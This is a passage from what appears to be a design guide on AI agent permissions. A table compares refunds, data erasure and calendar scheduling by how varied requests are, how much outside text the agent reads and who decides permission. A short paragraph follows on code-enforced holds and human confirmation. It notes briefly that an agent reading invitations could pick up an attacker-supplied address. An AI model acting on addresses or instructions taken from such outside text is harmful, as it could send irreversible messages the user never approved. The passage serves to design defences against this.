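| **How varied are the requests?** | Little | Hardly at all | Widely, as in "some time after lunch next week" |
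| **How much outside text is involved?** | Some, if the agent reads customers' emails | None should be | A lot, if the agent reads invitations |
| **Who translates?** | A button if the order is on screen, otherwise the model, with the worker confirming | Nobody: an administrator fills in a form | The model |
| **Who decides permission?** | Code, plus a supervisor from $500 | Code and a second administrator, with a delay before erasure | The model, within limits that code enforces |

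Small details can change what goes in the columns. If the calendar entry invites a customer, it sends an email that nobody can take back, and the address could have come from an invitation the agent has read. Code should then hold the entry until the worker has seen the guest list. If a refund is store credit that the shop can cancel, the shop can leave more to the model. For small amounts, it might let the model choose which order to refund without asking.
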